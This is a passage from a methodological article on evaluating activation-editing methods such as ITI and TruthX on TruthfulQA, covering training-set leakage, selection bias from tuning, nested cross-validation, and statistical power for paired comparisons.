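A question $j$ from the fitting set is itself one of the terms in the average. Its product with itself has the expected value $E|d_j|^2 = |\mu|^2 + \text{tr}(S)$, and its product with each of the other $n-1$ terms has the expected value $|\mu|^2$. Therefore

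$$E[d_j \cdot \bar{d}] = \frac{|\mu|^2 + \text{tr}(S)}{n} + \frac{n-1}{n}\,|\mu|^2 = |\mu|^2 + \frac{\text{tr}(S)}{n}$$

The excess, $\text{tr}(S)/n$, is the amount by which scoring on the training questions overstates the separation. If $\text{tr}(S)$ is 50 times $|\mu|^2$, fitted pairs look 125% better separated than new ones when $n$ is 40, 12.5% better when $n$ is 400, and about 6% better with all 817 questions. Scaling the direction to length one, as ITI does, divides both projections by the same number and barely changes the comparison.

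The factor of 50 is only an illustration, but there is reason to expect a wide scatter. *TruthFlow* (Wang, Cao and colleagues, 2025) plots the differences for individual questions in one layer of Llama-2-7B-Chat. Some follow the average direction, while others clearly depart from it. The plot reduces the activations to two dimensions, so it doesn't give the ratio. An experimenter with the activations can estimate it by summing the sample variances to get $\text{tr}(S)$, then subtracting $\text{tr}(S)/n$ from the squared length of $\bar{d}$ to estimate $|\mu|^2$. Without the subtraction, the estimate of $|\mu|^2$ is too high.

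This optimism concerns how well the direction separates reference answers, and doesn't imply that the model writes better answers to the fitted questions. ITI adds the same vector whatever the question, and each question has a weight of only 1/817 in a full-data edit. Under the same assumption about scatter, a typical question's own contribution is less than 1% of the vector's length, compared with about 12% at $n = 40$. Probe accuracy is more susceptible to this optimism because it measures separation directly. Multiple-choice scores are somewhere in between, because the model ranks the same reference answers that went into the average but does so through all its remaining layers.

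The formula probably gives too low a figure for TruthX. TruthX's direction is also a difference between two averages, but its encoder has already learned to push apart the true and false answers in its training set. The codes for those questions therefore look well separated before anyone computes the direction.

### Evidence on the size of the inflation

ITI needs little data, which suggests that it memorizes little. Li and colleagues write that it finds truthful directions with only a few hundred examples. On LLaMA-7B, it scored 43.5% when restricted to 5% of the questions and 42.3% in the two-fold test. As a method gets more data, its held-out score usually rises and its training score falls until the two nearly meet. If extra questions no longer raise the held-out score, the gap may already be small. This evidence is indirect, because the two runs may differ in other settings, and a held-out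 score that has stopped rising could still be well below the training score.

Zhang and colleagues tested TruthX with different amounts of data. Its true\*informative score was 63.77% with 40 questions for training and validation, and 65.78% with 408. Ten times as much data added only two points, so another doubling would probably add little. This weakens the main reason for releasing a checkpoint fitted on the whole benchmark. A checkpoint fitted on one fold should be almost as good to use, and the other half of the benchmark remains available to test it.

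Doing well with few questions is less reassuring for TruthX than for ITI, however, because TruthX has far more room to memorize. An ITI edit on 48 heads consists of 48 vectors of 128 numbers, or 6,144 in all, and each vector is an average multiplied by a scale. The three parts of TruthX's autoencoder have about 31 million weights, based on the layer sizes that Zhang and colleagues give. Each TruthX fold file is a 143 MB download, compared with about 0.14 MB for the ITI edit. Training also gives the decoder the activation for the true answer to each training question. A network of this size could do well on new questions and still do much better on the ones it was trained on.

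Zhang and colleagues also reran ITI on Llama-2-7B-Chat, using its "publicly-available models and outputs". The true\*informative score rose from 31.90% to 32.44%, and MC1 stayed at 34.64%. If the public model was fitted on all 817 questions, these scores already include the full benefit of leakage, and a gain of about half a point is hard to reconcile with a large leakage effect.

A small total gain doesn't prove that the leak was small, because a harmful side effect could have offset the leak's benefit. Truthfulness rose from 36.96% to 41.74%, but informativeness fell from 86.29% to 77.72%, and the edited model replied "I have no comment" to 187 of the 817 questions. Storing the edit as bias terms may have contributed to the side effect. The original method changes activations only while the model writes its answer, whereas bias terms act on every token, including those in the question.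 Justin Ji, who made the later models with the edit built in, warns in likenneth's repository that this difference means the two versions are not exactly comparable. He recommends applying the biases only to tokens after the prompt, as the pyvene version does.

Other reruns of ITI on the same model also found small effects.

| Rerun on Llama-2-7B-Chat | Measure | Without ITI | With ITI |
|---|---|---|---|
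| Zhang and colleagues | True\*informative | 31.90 | 32.44 |
| *In-Context Sharpness as Alerts* | True\*informative | 55.8 | 52.5 |
| *The Truth Stays in the Family* | Truthfulness only | 56.40 | 57.64 |

In *In-Context Sharpness as Alerts* (2024), the multiple-choice score also barely changed, from 33.5% to 33.7%. *The Truth Stays in the Family* (2026) used GPT-5.1 graders and reports 25.56% informativeness for the unedited model, against 86.29% in the TruthX paper. *Truth Forest* (2023), which tests a refinement of ITI, reports 58.6% true\*informative for the unedited model and 76.7% with its own edit. When Zhang and colleagues reran that edit, they got 31.90% for the unedited model and 54.56% with the edit. Because baselines differ this much for nominally the same model, comparing papers cannot isolate the effect of leakage.

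In the IDEEA experiments, ITI's directions came from a separate half of the benchmark, and ITI lowered the score of instruction-tuned Llama 2 by 5.8 points. In Zhang and colleagues' rerun, the public version of ITI raised the score by 0.5 points. Leakage would produce a difference in that direction, but so could differences in the judge, prompt or intervention strength, and the two experiments' baseline scores already differ by 25 points.

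No published experiment appears to compare a full-data edit with held-out folds for the same activation-editing method and model while keeping everything else the same, so the inflation from full-data checkpoints is unmeasured. Indirect evidence suggests that the effect on generated answers is small for ITI. There is no comparable evidence for a full-data TruthX edit, and its larger capacity is a reason for more caution.

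### Scoring and releasing an edit properly

An evaluator who has two fold files and the list of questions each was fitted on can get a score free of leakage without fitting anything. For each question, the evaluator loads the file that was not fitted on it, generates an answer and grades it, then pools the 817 grades. The unedited model should answer with the same prompt, and the same judge should grade its answers.

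One further run would supply the missing measurement. Answer each question again, this time with the file that was fitted on it, and compare the two grades:

$$\text{inflation} = \frac{1}{817}\sum_{q=1}^{817}\left(s_q^{\text{seen}} - s_q^{\text{unseen}}\right)$$

Here $s_q$ is the grade for question $q$. Each question serves as its own control, and the model, the strength and the judge stay fixed. The result would apply to edits fitted on half the benchmark. An averaged direction fitted on all 817 questions should show about half as much optimism in its projections as one fitted on half of them, according to the formula for the excess, but the formula does not guarantee this for a trained autoencoder.

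If a developer publishes the list of fitting and validation questions with the weights, evaluators can score the model on the remaining questions. Listing the full text of each question is safer than listing row numbers, which may change when someone revises the dataset. If the developer also releases an edit fitted on the whole benchmark, the model card should identify it as such and attribute the cross-validated score to the fitting procedure rather than to that edit. An evaluator who has only an edit fitted on the whole benchmark can refit the method within cross-validation folds or test the edit on questions from another source.

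The list matters just as much when someone builds on an existing edit. In *Mitigating Large Language Model Hallucination with Faithful Finetuning*, Hu, He and colleagues (2024) trained models on HaluEval and stressed that this data is entirely different from their test sets, which include TruthfulQA. They also tested models that combine this training with TruthX, which learned from TruthfulQA. For those models, the training and test data are separate only if each TruthfulQA question was scored with the TruthX fold file that was not fitted on it.

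A checkpoint fitted on the whole benchmark should never serve as a baseline on that benchmark. Leakage could raise its score and hide a real improvement by the newer method, while a flaw in the released version, such as an edit that also acts on the prompt, could lower its score and make the newer method look better than it is. Researchers often copy baseline figures instead of rerunning the baselines, so later papers can repeat the error. Hu and colleagues list figures for ITI that match those from Zhang and colleagues' rerun. Refitting the older method on the same folds as the new one avoids both errors, and for ITI, refitting requires little more than recording activations and averaging them.

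## Choosing heads, layers and strength with nested cross-validation

Refitting an edit within folds prevents the test questions from influencing its truthful directions. But the experimenter must also choose the number of heads, the strength and the prompt, usually by trying many configurations and keeping the one that scores best. Reporting that best score is fold reuse, because the experimenter used the same questions to choose the configuration and to score it. Nested cross-validation avoids this by making every choice without the questions used for the final score.

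### Why the best of several scores is too high

Suppose an experimenter compares $m$ configurations that are all equally good. Each score is the true success rate $p$ plus an error that depends on which questions are in the sample. Part of the error is common to all the configurations, since a sample with many easy questions raises every score. The rest differs from one configuration to the next, and the highest score usually belongs to a configuration for which this part happened to be favourable. In symbols, the score of configuration $i$ is

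$$s_i = p + SE\left(\sqrt{\rho}\,Z_0 + \sqrt{1-\rho}\,Z_i\right)$$

where $SE$ is the standard error of a single score, $\rho$ is the correlation between the scores of any two configurations, and the $Z$s are independent draws from a standard normal distribution. The shared draw $Z_0$ is zero on average and has no effect on which configuration wins. The expected excess of the winning score over $p$, which is the selection bias, is therefore

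$$E[\max_i s_i] - p = SE\,\sqrt{1-\rho}\;E[\max(Z_1,\dots,Z_m)]$$

The last factor is about 0.56 for two configurations, 1.16 for five, 1.87 for 20 and 2.51 for 100. With 20 configurations, a true rate of 40% and a correlation of 0.8, the bias on 41 questions is 7.65 × 0.447 × 1.87, or about 6.4 points. On all 817 questions it is 1.4 points.

| Questions used to choose and score | 5 configurations | 20 configurations | 100 configurations |
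|---|---|---|---|
| 41 | 4.0 | 6.4 | 8.6 |
| 408 | 1.3 | 2.0 | 2.7 |
| 817 | 0.9 | 1.4 | 1.9 |

The number of questions affects the bias more than the number of configurations does. Trying 100 configurations instead of five roughly doubles the bias, while using 41 questions instead of 817 multiplies it by about 4.5.

The correlation of 0.8 is an assumption, but an experimenter can measure it. If two equally good configurations get different grades on a fraction $D$ of the $n$ questions, $SE\sqrt{1-\rho}$ equals $\sqrt{D/2n}$. At a success rate of 40%, a correlation of 0.8 means the grades differ on about 10% of the questions.

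The formula gives a rough check on HiDRA's two gains of 4.2 points, each apparently the best result from eleven strengths tried on the 40 or so test questions. If all eleven were equally good, the bias would be about 5.5 points at a correlation of 0.8 and 2.7 points at 0.95.

If one configuration is far better than the others, it wins on almost any sample and its score is barely inflated. The bias is largest when the configurations differ little, and real sweeps can be noisy enough to hide how little they differ. *REAL* (Zhan, Liu and colleagues, 2026), which introduces a method that selects heads with trained autoencoders, reports results for ITI on Llama-2-7B-Chat with different numbers of heads. Multiple-choice accuracy was 33.9% with 30 heads, 32.8% with 48 and 30.2% with 50. Adding two low-ranked heads is unlikely to lower accuracy by 2.6 points, so choosing the number of heads with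 the highest score in this sweep partly selects for noise.

### Three classic studies

Much of the early evidence comes from medicine, where a dataset may have a few dozen patients and thousands of measurements for each. Ambroise and McLachlan (2002), in *Selection bias in gene extraction on the basis of microarray gene-expression data*, studied classifiers that use gene activity to tell tumours from normal tissue, including on a dataset of 62 colon samples and 2,000 genes. Earlier researchers had reported very low error rates with only a few genes, but they had chosen the genes using all the samples and cross-validated only the later steps. When Ambroise and McLachlan did the same with a simple linear classifier, its error fell to 6.5% with three genes. When they chose the genes separately within each fold, the error was about 15%.

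They then shuffled the labels 20 times, so that the genes carried no information about them. With a second type of classifier, choosing genes using all the samples still gave an error near zero for 128 genes and about 10% for eight. Choosing the genes again within each fold gave an error of 40–45%, about the same as guessing.

Ranking all 1,024 heads on the whole benchmark and then cross-validating only the directions would repeat this mistake. The effect on an edit's score should be much smaller, because ITI ranks heads on hundreds of questions and the ranking affects the written answers only indirectly. An experimenter can run the same control by shuffling the true and false labels within each question and repeating the whole procedure. A large gain with shuffled labels would point to an error in the code or to an effect unrelated to truth. A small gain wouldn't rule out selection bias,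 because random directions barely change what LLaMA-7B writes. The configurations in this control would therefore give nearly identical answers, and picking the best one could raise the score only slightly by chance.

Varma and Simon (2006), in *Bias in error estimation when using cross-validation for model selection*, isolated the effect of tuning on error estimates. They generated at least 1,000 datasets for each simulation, each with 40 samples in two equal classes and 6,000 features. In the main experiment the features were pure noise, so no classifier could do better than a 50% error rate on new data. They tuned a classifier with one setting by tenfold cross-validation, and another type with two settings by leaving out one sample at a time. The lowest cross-validation error averaged 37.8% for the first and 41.7% for the second, but both averaged 50% error on 20,000 fresh samples.

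Nested cross-validation estimated the first classifier's error at 54.2%, which is slightly too pessimistic. Varma and Simon attribute this to training on 39 samples instead of 40, but extra training data can't help when the features are noise. A more likely cause is that removing one sample from a balanced set leaves its class in the minority, which biases the classifier towards the wrong answer. Larger folds with a mix of classes mostly avoid this.

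*On Over-fitting in Model Selection and Subsequent Selection Bias in Performance Evaluation* (Cawley and Talbot, 2010) reports smaller biases on 13 standard benchmarks with 140 to 1,300 training examples. Cawley and Talbot tuned two settings of a classifier either once on all the data or separately within each of ten folds. Tuning once gave a lower error on all 13 benchmarks, by 0.02 to 1.19 percentage points. These biases are probably a better guide to tuning on all of TruthfulQA than Varma and Simon's 12-point bias on 40 noisy samples. Their case is closer to tuning and scoring on 41 questions.

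Cawley and Talbot also found that a larger search can produce a worse model as well as a misleading score. They compared a classifier that had one scaling setting for all features with a more flexible version that had one per feature. The flexible version could reproduce the simpler one's results, so with perfect tuning it would never do worse. On a heart-disease benchmark, it improved the score used for tuning but raised the error on test data from 16.7% to 22.8%. The flexible version was significantly better on only one of the 13 benchmarks. Giving each of ITI's 48 heads its own tuned strength would carry the same risk.

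### The procedure for an ITI-type edit

Nested cross-validation has an inner loop that makes the choices and an outer loop that scores the result. *Cross-validation pitfalls when selecting and assessing regression and classification models* (2014) traces the idea to the statistician Stone, who pointed out that choosing a model and assessing it require different kinds of cross-validation. For an edit like ITI, the procedure could look like this:

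```
put near-duplicate questions into groups
deal the groups into 5 outer folds            # about 163 questions each

for each outer fold T:
    D = all questions outside T               # about 654
    deal the groups in D into 4 inner folds   # about 163 questions each

    for each inner fold V:
        F = all questions in D outside V      # about 490
        BUILD(F)
        for each of the 20 configurations c:
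            answer V with edit c; save the grades

    c* = configuration with the best average grade over D
    BUILD(D)
    answer T with edit c*; save the grades

final score = average of the 817 outer grades

BUILD(X):
    split X 4:1 by question
    fit one probe per head on the larger part
    rank the heads on the smaller part
    compute directions and scales from X
    take any example questions for the prompt from X
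```

The 20 configurations could combine two values of K, five strengths and two prompts. If the experimenter also wants to compare ways of computing the direction, those belong in the list too.

For each outer fold, the model answers about 654 questions under each of 20 configurations in the inner loop, which makes roughly 13,070 answers. Across five outer folds, the total is 65,360. The outer loop adds 817 answers, and the unedited model needs another 817. On the generation track, each answer also needs two grades.

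Building the edits takes little work by comparison. The procedure calls BUILD 25 times, but the experimenter has to record the unedited model's activations only once, because its activations for one question don't depend on the other questions. Tuning on multiple-choice scores would avoid generating and grading answers, but it may select the wrong strength for generation, because the best strengths for the two tracks can differ widely, as they did for TruthX.

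Only the outer-loop score is fit to report. *Reliable estimation of prediction errors for QSAR models under model uncertainty* (2014), a study of models that predict chemical properties, found that outer-loop errors were unbiased for the training size used, but selection bias made inner-loop errors unreliable. In its simulations, leaving out one item at a time in the inner loop tended to select overly complex models, and leaving out too many could select overly simple ones, so four inner folds are a reasonable compromise.

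Nested cross-validation protects against leakage only from choices made inside the loops. If the experimenter sees a disappointing outer score, adds more strengths and runs everything again, the outer folds have become tuning data.

### When the outer folds choose different configurations

Three outer folds might choose a strength of 15 and two a strength of 20, so the final score would average results from different settings. *Optimal classifier selection and negative bias in error rate estimation* (2009) makes the same point about nested cross-validation in general. Averaging across settings is legitimate because the score estimates how well the whole procedure works, including how it chooses a configuration.

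The inner scores help show whether the disagreement matters. If strengths of 15 and 20 score within a point of each other in every fold, either is fine. Cawley and Talbot found a similar pattern when they tuned a classifier on different validation sets of 256 examples. The chosen settings varied, but most performed about equally well. With 64 examples, both the settings and their performance varied much more. If the folds choose very different configurations and their outer scores fall well below the inner ones, the search is probably too large for the data. The remedy is to compare fewer configurations, preferably chosen before seeing the outer scores.

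Averaging settings can also reduce error. Cawley and Talbot tested the common shortcut of tuning on the first five training sets and using the median of each setting for all of them. Even on artificial data with no overlap between training and test examples, the medians gave lower error than settings tuned on one training set, because averaging removed some of the noise. In nested cross-validation, an experimenter can compute a median strength from the inner folds of $D$. Taking the median across outer folds would cause leakage, because each fold's test questions helped to choose the settings in the other four.

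To produce the edit for release, the experimenter should run the inner loop once more on all 817 questions, choose a configuration and build the final edit from the whole benchmark. This takes another 16,340 answers. *Diagnostic and prognostic prediction using gene expression profiles in high-dimensional microarray data* (2003) gives similar advice for medical classifiers. The experimenter should not release the configuration from the highest-scoring outer fold and quote that score. They can also release the edit from one outer fold, which leaves about 163 unused questions for outside tests.

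### Cheaper designs

| Design with 20 configurations | Edited answers | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Nested, five outer and four inner folds | 66,177 | Cost |
| One locked split into halves | 8,588 | Standard error of 2.4 points instead of 1.7 |
| Five repeated splits into halves | 42,940 | Test sets overlap |
| Five-fold cross-validation with a correction | 16,340 | The correction is approximate |
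| One configuration fixed in advance | 817 | It may be a poor choice |

The simplest alternative is a locked split. The experimenter sets aside 408 questions, makes every choice by cross-validation on the other 409, and then tests once on the 408. This removes selection bias as effectively as nesting. *Machine learning algorithm validation with a limited sample size* (2019) found that both designs gave chance-level scores at every sample size in simulations with pure noise. But the locked split's score comes from half as many questions, and a different split could give a noticeably different result.

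Repeating the split five times and averaging makes the result less dependent on any one split. But the repeats share questions, so they aren't five independent tests. If each split randomly halved the 817 questions, about 26 would never be in a test set, while others would be in several.

Fixing the configuration in advance removes the search and its bias. The experimenter still needs ordinary cross-validation to keep the test questions from influencing the directions and head rankings. Good values are hard to choose in advance because suitable strengths vary between models, and a strength copied from a TruthfulQA paper isn't independent of the benchmark. Tuning on a different dataset avoids that dependence, but the best strength for that dataset may not suit TruthfulQA.

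Tibshirani and Tibshirani proposed another shortcut in 2009, which estimates the bias from the scores of an ordinary cross-validation. Let $s_j(c)$ be the score of configuration $c$ on fold $j$, let $\hat{c}$ be the configuration with the best overall score, and let $J$ be the number of folds. Written for scores instead of error rates, the estimated bias is

$$\hat{b} = \frac{1}{J}\sum_{j=1}^{J}\left[\max_c s_j(c) - s_j(\hat{c})\right]$$

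The experimenter subtracts $\hat{b}$ from the overall score of $\hat{c}$, because the advantage of picking a winner separately on each fold should resemble the advantage of picking one on the whole dataset.

How closely the correction matches the true bias depends on the number of folds. If all configurations are equally good and the true bias is $b$, the best score on a single fold is too high by about $\sqrt{J}\,b$, because the fold has only $1/J$ of the questions. The overall winner's fold scores are too high by $b$ on average, so the correction is about $(\sqrt{J}-1)\,b$. This equals $b$ with four folds, but is 24% too large with five and more than twice $b$ with ten. For 20 configurations on 817 questions, the true bias is 1.4 points, but the correction is about 1.8 with five folds and 3.1 with ten. The correction is useful when someone has kept the fold scores but can't rerun the model.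 It doesn't remove bias from directions or head rankings computed with the test questions.

Another way to reduce computation is to try fewer configurations. Hundia, Goyal and colleagues (2026) did this in *Sweep Less, Steer More* for edits that act on a whole layer. At each layer, they measured how far apart the activations for the two kinds of training answer were along the steering direction, relative to their spread. They then steered only at the three layers with the clearest separation. The measure uses activations already recorded to build the edit, and no validation or test questions.

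They tested the idea on three models and five multiple-choice behaviours, including sycophancy and hallucination. A full sweep of 22 layers and five strengths took 110 runs. The three-layer search took 15 runs and kept a median of 97% of the full sweep's gain. Using only the top layer took five runs and kept 83%. In nested cross-validation on TruthfulQA, cutting 110 configurations to 15 would reduce the number of inner answers from about 359,000 to 49,000. It would also reduce selection bias in the inner scores by about a third, according to the formula above.

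Some results fell well below the median. For hallucination on Gemma-2-9B, steering raised accuracy from 32% to 76% with the three-layer search, compared with 96% with the full sweep. Each test set had only 50 questions. In written answers, the three-layer search kept a median of 90–100% of the gain, depending on which tokens supplied the activations. Hundia and colleagues did not test selection among ITI's individual heads.

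### When nesting is unnecessary

*Nested cross-validation when selecting classifiers is overzealous for most practical applications* (Wainer and Cawley, 2018) compared nested cross-validation with "flat" cross-validation, which uses the same folds to tune an algorithm and estimate its accuracy. Across 12 classification algorithms and 115 datasets, flat cross-validation generally led to an algorithm about as good in practice as nested cross-validation did, provided the algorithms had few settings to tune. This is compatible with the 2010 warning about selection bias, which Cawley co-wrote, because a biased estimate can still pick a good algorithm if the bias is similar for all the candidates.

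If a developer only wants to choose between two edits for a product, flat cross-validation will probably choose well enough, provided each edit has a few settings and the developer searches both equally thoroughly on several hundred questions. The developer shouldn't then quote the winner's score as an estimate of its performance, because the winner was selected twice, first among settings and then between edits.

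Most papers on activation editing report a gain over the unedited model. All the bias in that comparison favours the edit, so it doesn't cancel out. The biases also differ when one method has 100 configurations and the other has five. Even treating two methods the same way doesn't guarantee equal bias. When Cawley and Talbot applied the median shortcut to two classifiers on the heart-disease benchmark, it lowered one's error by 1.01 points and the other's by 0.27.

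The bias from skipping the nesting can still be small. It averaged 0.7 points in the IDEEA experiments, whereas the formula gives 1.6 points for nine equally good configurations on 408 questions at a correlation of 0.8. The measured bias may be smaller because the configurations' answers had a correlation above 0.8 or because the configurations differed in quality. A bias of this size could account for much of a two-point gain, though it hardly matters for a gain of 12 points.

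### Held-out selection in recent steering experiments

In *Where Steering Signals Come From*, Ye, Ran and colleagues (2026) studied which activations make the best steering vectors and repeated their main comparisons with held-out selection. The sources they compared included the activation at the last token of a prompt that asks for a behaviour and the average activation over an answer that already shows it. Their tasks included making a model mention coffee, sound happy, refuse a request or give nonsensical answers.

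In the main experiment, they reported the best score from a grid of layers and strengths. For the check, they randomly split the evaluation questions into validation and test sets five times, chose the layers and strength using only the validation questions, and scored that configuration on the test questions. The table gives the advantage of the prompt source over the answer source, in percentage points. The first column is the difference between their published averages.

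| Model | Best of the grid | Held-out selection |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 21.7 | 19.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 31.3 | 28.7 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 30.5 | 28.1 |

The advantage shrank by about two points on each model but remained large, which is good evidence that tuning on the test questions didn't create the result. It is weaker evidence about absolute scores, because both sources had the same search and much of their bias would cancel in the difference. Ye and colleagues acknowledge that their best-of-grid scores may overstate what a single setting chosen in advance would achieve. None of their tasks measures honesty, and an advantage of 20 to 30 points would still be large after a loss that would erase many TruthfulQA gains.

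REAL's results on TruthfulQA show how much accuracy can depend on the choice of configuration. Zhan and colleagues divided the benchmark into 326 training, 82 validation and 409 test questions. Their headline result was not always the best in a sweep. On Llama-2-7B-Chat, they reported a headline multiple-choice accuracy of 37.0% with 48 heads, although 30 heads reached 40.7%.

For two other models, the headline score is the highest in the sweep of codebook sizes. On Qwen2.5-7B, REAL raised accuracy from 39.5% to 45.6% with a 32-entry codebook (the set of vectors its autoencoder uses to represent activations). The four other sizes gave between 39.8% and 41.7%. On Llama-3.1-8B, the chosen size gave 42.1%, while the others gave between 37.6% and 39.2%, close to the unedited model's 38.6%. The headline scores include selection bias if Zhan and colleagues chose the size from the sweep's scores,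 but not if they chose it on their validation questions. For five equally good sizes on 817 questions, the formula gives a bias of only about 0.9 points, so question sampling alone is unlikely to explain the peaks. Differences between training runs could add to the bias. However the size was chosen, most of the gain on these two models depends on it.

Choosing heads is a larger search than choosing a strength, and Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, tested how much the choice of heads matters. They built edits for Alpaca-7B using 60% of TruthfulQA's questions and kept the rest for validation and testing. With ITI's usual edit, the 16 heads with the most accurate probes clearly beat random sets of 16 heads across 16 draws. When they replaced ITI's fixed vectors with stronger edits, trained to make true answers more likely than false ones, random sets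 of heads often did as well as the selected ones. They also tried 24 random heads one at a time, and five of them, none with high probe accuracy, matched the result of training across the whole model.

The five were the best of 24, so luck probably raised some of their scores. The comparison between sets of 16 heads is less affected by this problem, and it suggests that the value of head selection depends on the edit. For ITI, the ranking affects the score and has to be redone inside every fold. For a trained edit, an experimenter could draw the heads at random before looking at any scores, which would remove one choice from the search with little loss in performance on generated answers. The selected heads did slightly better on multiple choice.

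## How large a gain must be before 817 questions can show it

Even without leakage, an edit's measured gain depends partly on chance. The standard error of a single score doesn't measure this uncertainty correctly, because the gain is the difference between the edited and unedited models' scores on the same questions.

### Counting the questions that separate the two versions

Suppose a judge marks each answer right (both true and informative) or wrong. Questions that both versions get right, or both get wrong, tell us nothing about which version is better. The evidence comes from discordant questions, which one version gets right and the other gets wrong. Let $b$ be the number that only the edited model gets right and $c$ the number that only the unedited model gets right. The gain $g$ and the discordant share $D$ are

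$$g = \frac{b-c}{n}, \qquad D = \frac{b+c}{n}$$

If the edit makes no difference overall, each discordant question is as likely to favour one version as the other, like a coin toss. McNemar's test compares the observed imbalance with what coin tosses would produce:

$$z = \frac{b-c}{\sqrt{b+c}}$$

A value beyond 1.96 in either direction is significant at the 5% level, which means that a useless edit would produce one only about 5% of the time. With fewer than about 25 discordant questions, it is safer to compute the coin-toss probabilities exactly. For an interval around the gain, the evaluator needs the paired standard error. When every grade is 0 or 1, the general formula that Miller gives for paired differences comes to almost exactly

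$$SE_{\text{paired}} = \sqrt{\frac{D-g^2}{n}}$$

For example, suppose an unedited model gets 327 of 817 questions right, or 40.0%. The edit corrects 98 wrong answers and makes 65 right answers wrong, which raises the score to 44.1%. The 163 discordant questions give a $z$ of 2.6. The standard error of the gain is 1.6 points, and its 95% interval runs from 1.0 to 7.1 points. Someone who treated the two scores as coming from separate sets of questions would get a standard error of 2.4 points and an interval from −0.7 to 8.8, and would miss the effect.

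Two overall scores aren't enough to run the test, because $b$ and $c$ can't be worked out from them. Li and colleagues print LLaMA-7B's answers with and without ITI and count those that changed from false to true or the reverse, which makes the calculation possible for truthfulness. In three categories (subjective questions, superstitions and weather), 18 of 48 answers became true and one became false. So many changes in one direction would be very unlikely by chance, but these categories improved more than the benchmark as a whole, and some of the new "true" answers are just "I have no comment".

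### The smallest gain the benchmark can detect

Power is the probability that a test detects a real gain of a given size. For 80% power at the 5% level, the true gain has to be about 2.8 standard errors (1.96 for significance plus 0.84 for power). Ignoring the small $g^2$ term, the smallest detectable gain is

$$\delta = 2.8\sqrt{\frac{D}{n}}$$

| Discordant share | Detectable with 408 questions | Detectable with 817 questions | Questions needed for a 3-point gain |
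|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 4.4 points | 3.1 points | 870 |
| 20% | 6.2 points | 4.4 points | 1,740 |
| 40% | 8.8 points | 6.2 points | 3,490 |

If 20% of the questions are discordant, TruthfulQA can therefore detect a gain of about 4.4 points. Detecting a 3-point gain would require more than twice as many questions as the benchmark has.

The 20% is a reasonable assumption. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) compared more than 100,000 pairs of models and found that the variance of the paired difference is usually close to $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the model's score. At a score of 40%, this would mean about 24% discordant questions. Wang's pairs were mostly different models or agents on tests of correctness, whereas a weak edit may change far fewer answers. ITI changed 40% of the truth grades in the three categories above.

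At 20% discordance, an observed gain above about 3.1 points is significant, even if it is below 4.4. If the true gain is only 2 points, the test detects it about a quarter of the time. Even with no leakage, every significant positive result would then overstate the true gain by at least half, because it has to exceed 3.1 points.

When the IDEEA experiments reran ITI, it lowered the score of instruction-tuned Llama 2 by 5.8 points on about 408 questions. That drop is 2.6 standard errors if 20% of the grades changed, but only 1.9 if 40% did. *evalci* (2026), which introduces a software library for comparing models, reanalyzes a public comparison on larger benchmarks and finds that a third of the gaps between neighbouring ranks are not significant after correction for the number of comparisons.

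### Why cross-validated results are not independent

The calculations so far treat the 817 differences as independent, which is correct for a locked test set and one finished edit but not for cross-validation. The model answers all questions in a fold under the same edit, so a poor truthful direction lowers their grades together. Questions in different folds are also connected, because each was used to fit the edit applied to the others.

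Bengio and Grandvalet (2004), in *No Unbiased Estimator of the Variance of K-Fold Cross-Validation*, showed that this dependence has no general remedy. For folds of $m$ questions each, the variance of the cross-validated average is

$$\text{Var} = \frac{1}{n}\sigma^2 + \frac{m-1}{n}\omega + \frac{n-m}{n}\gamma$$

Here $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the result on one question, $\omega$ is the covariance between two questions in the same fold, and $\gamma$ is the covariance between two questions in different folds. The usual standard error includes only the first term. The other two terms can matter even when the covariances are tiny, because there are many pairs of questions. If $\omega$ and $\gamma$ both equal $\sigma^2/817$, the true variance is twice the usual estimate.

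No formula can recover the missing terms from a single cross-validation without further assumptions. An unbiased estimator would have to combine squares and products of the question-level results, using weights that match the three coefficients above and so add up to 1. But the expected value of every square or product also contains the square of the unknown mean, which cancels only if the weights add up to 0, so no such estimator exists.

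The theorem also covers paired differences. It applies to two-fold cross-validation, because the edit tested on each half is trained on the other, and to repeated cross-validation with new folds, because the repeats reuse the same questions. In simulations with linear regression, Bengio and Grandvalet found that the neglected covariances mattered little when the sample was large and every training set led to nearly the same fit. When outliers made the fits unstable, the error in the estimated variance could be as large as the variance.

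A common approximate remedy comes from Nadeau and Bengio (2003), in *Inference for the Generalization Error*. They considered an experimenter who draws $J$ random splits and records the gain on each. If $S^2$ is the sample variance of these gains, the corrected standard error of their average is

$$SE_{\text{corrected}} = \sqrt{\left(\frac{1}{J}+\frac{n_{\text{test}}}{n_{\text{train}}}\right)S^2}$$

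Without the correction, the brackets would contain only $1/J$. Researchers often apply the same formula to ordinary folds. Suppose five folds give gains of 2, 6, 3, 7 and 2 points, averaging 4. The uncorrected standard error is 1.05 points, and the 95% interval, using the $t$ distribution because there are only five values, runs from 1.1 to 6.9. The correction raises the standard error to 1.57 and widens the interval to between −0.4 and 8.4. The added term depends only on the sizes of the two sets, though, so it is the same for stable and unstable edits.

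### An interval that allows for the dependence

In *Cross-validation*, Bates, Hastie and Tibshirani (2021) proved that, for ordinary linear regression, a cross-validated score estimates the average error of models fitted on many possible training sets better than it estimates the error of the model actually fitted. Their simulations with logistic regression, the type of classifier used for linear probes, showed a weaker version of the same pattern. This is another reason to attribute a cross-validated gain to the method of building an edit rather than to one released edit.

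They also found that the usual intervals can be much too narrow. In a simulation with 90 observations and 1,000 features, intervals meant to miss the true error 10% of the time missed it 31% of the time, and would have had to be about 1.6 times as wide to reach the 10% target.

Their remedy is also called nested cross-validation, but its inner loop measures uncertainty instead of choosing a configuration:

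1. Set one fold aside and cross-validate on the remaining folds. Call the average result $\bar e_{\text{in}}$.
2. Fit the model on all the remaining folds and test it on the fold set aside. Call the average $\bar e_{\text{out}}$.
3. Record the squared gap between the two averages, and subtract the part due to the limited size of the outer fold, which is the variance of its results divided by its number of questions.
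4. Repeat for every fold and for many random divisions into folds, then average.

The result estimates the mean squared error of cross-validation:

$$\widehat{\text{MSE}} = \text{mean}\left[(\bar e_{\text{in}}-\bar e_{\text{out}})^2\right] - \text{mean}\left[\frac{\text{Var}(e_{\text{out}})}{n_{\text{out}}}\right]$$

With $K$ folds, Bates and colleagues multiply this by $(K-1)/K$, because the inner loop uses a smaller sample. A 95% interval is the nested estimate, corrected for the smaller training sets, plus or minus $1.96\sqrt{\widehat{\text{MSE}}}$. The table shows how often their 90% intervals missed the error of the fitted model; the correct rate is 10%.

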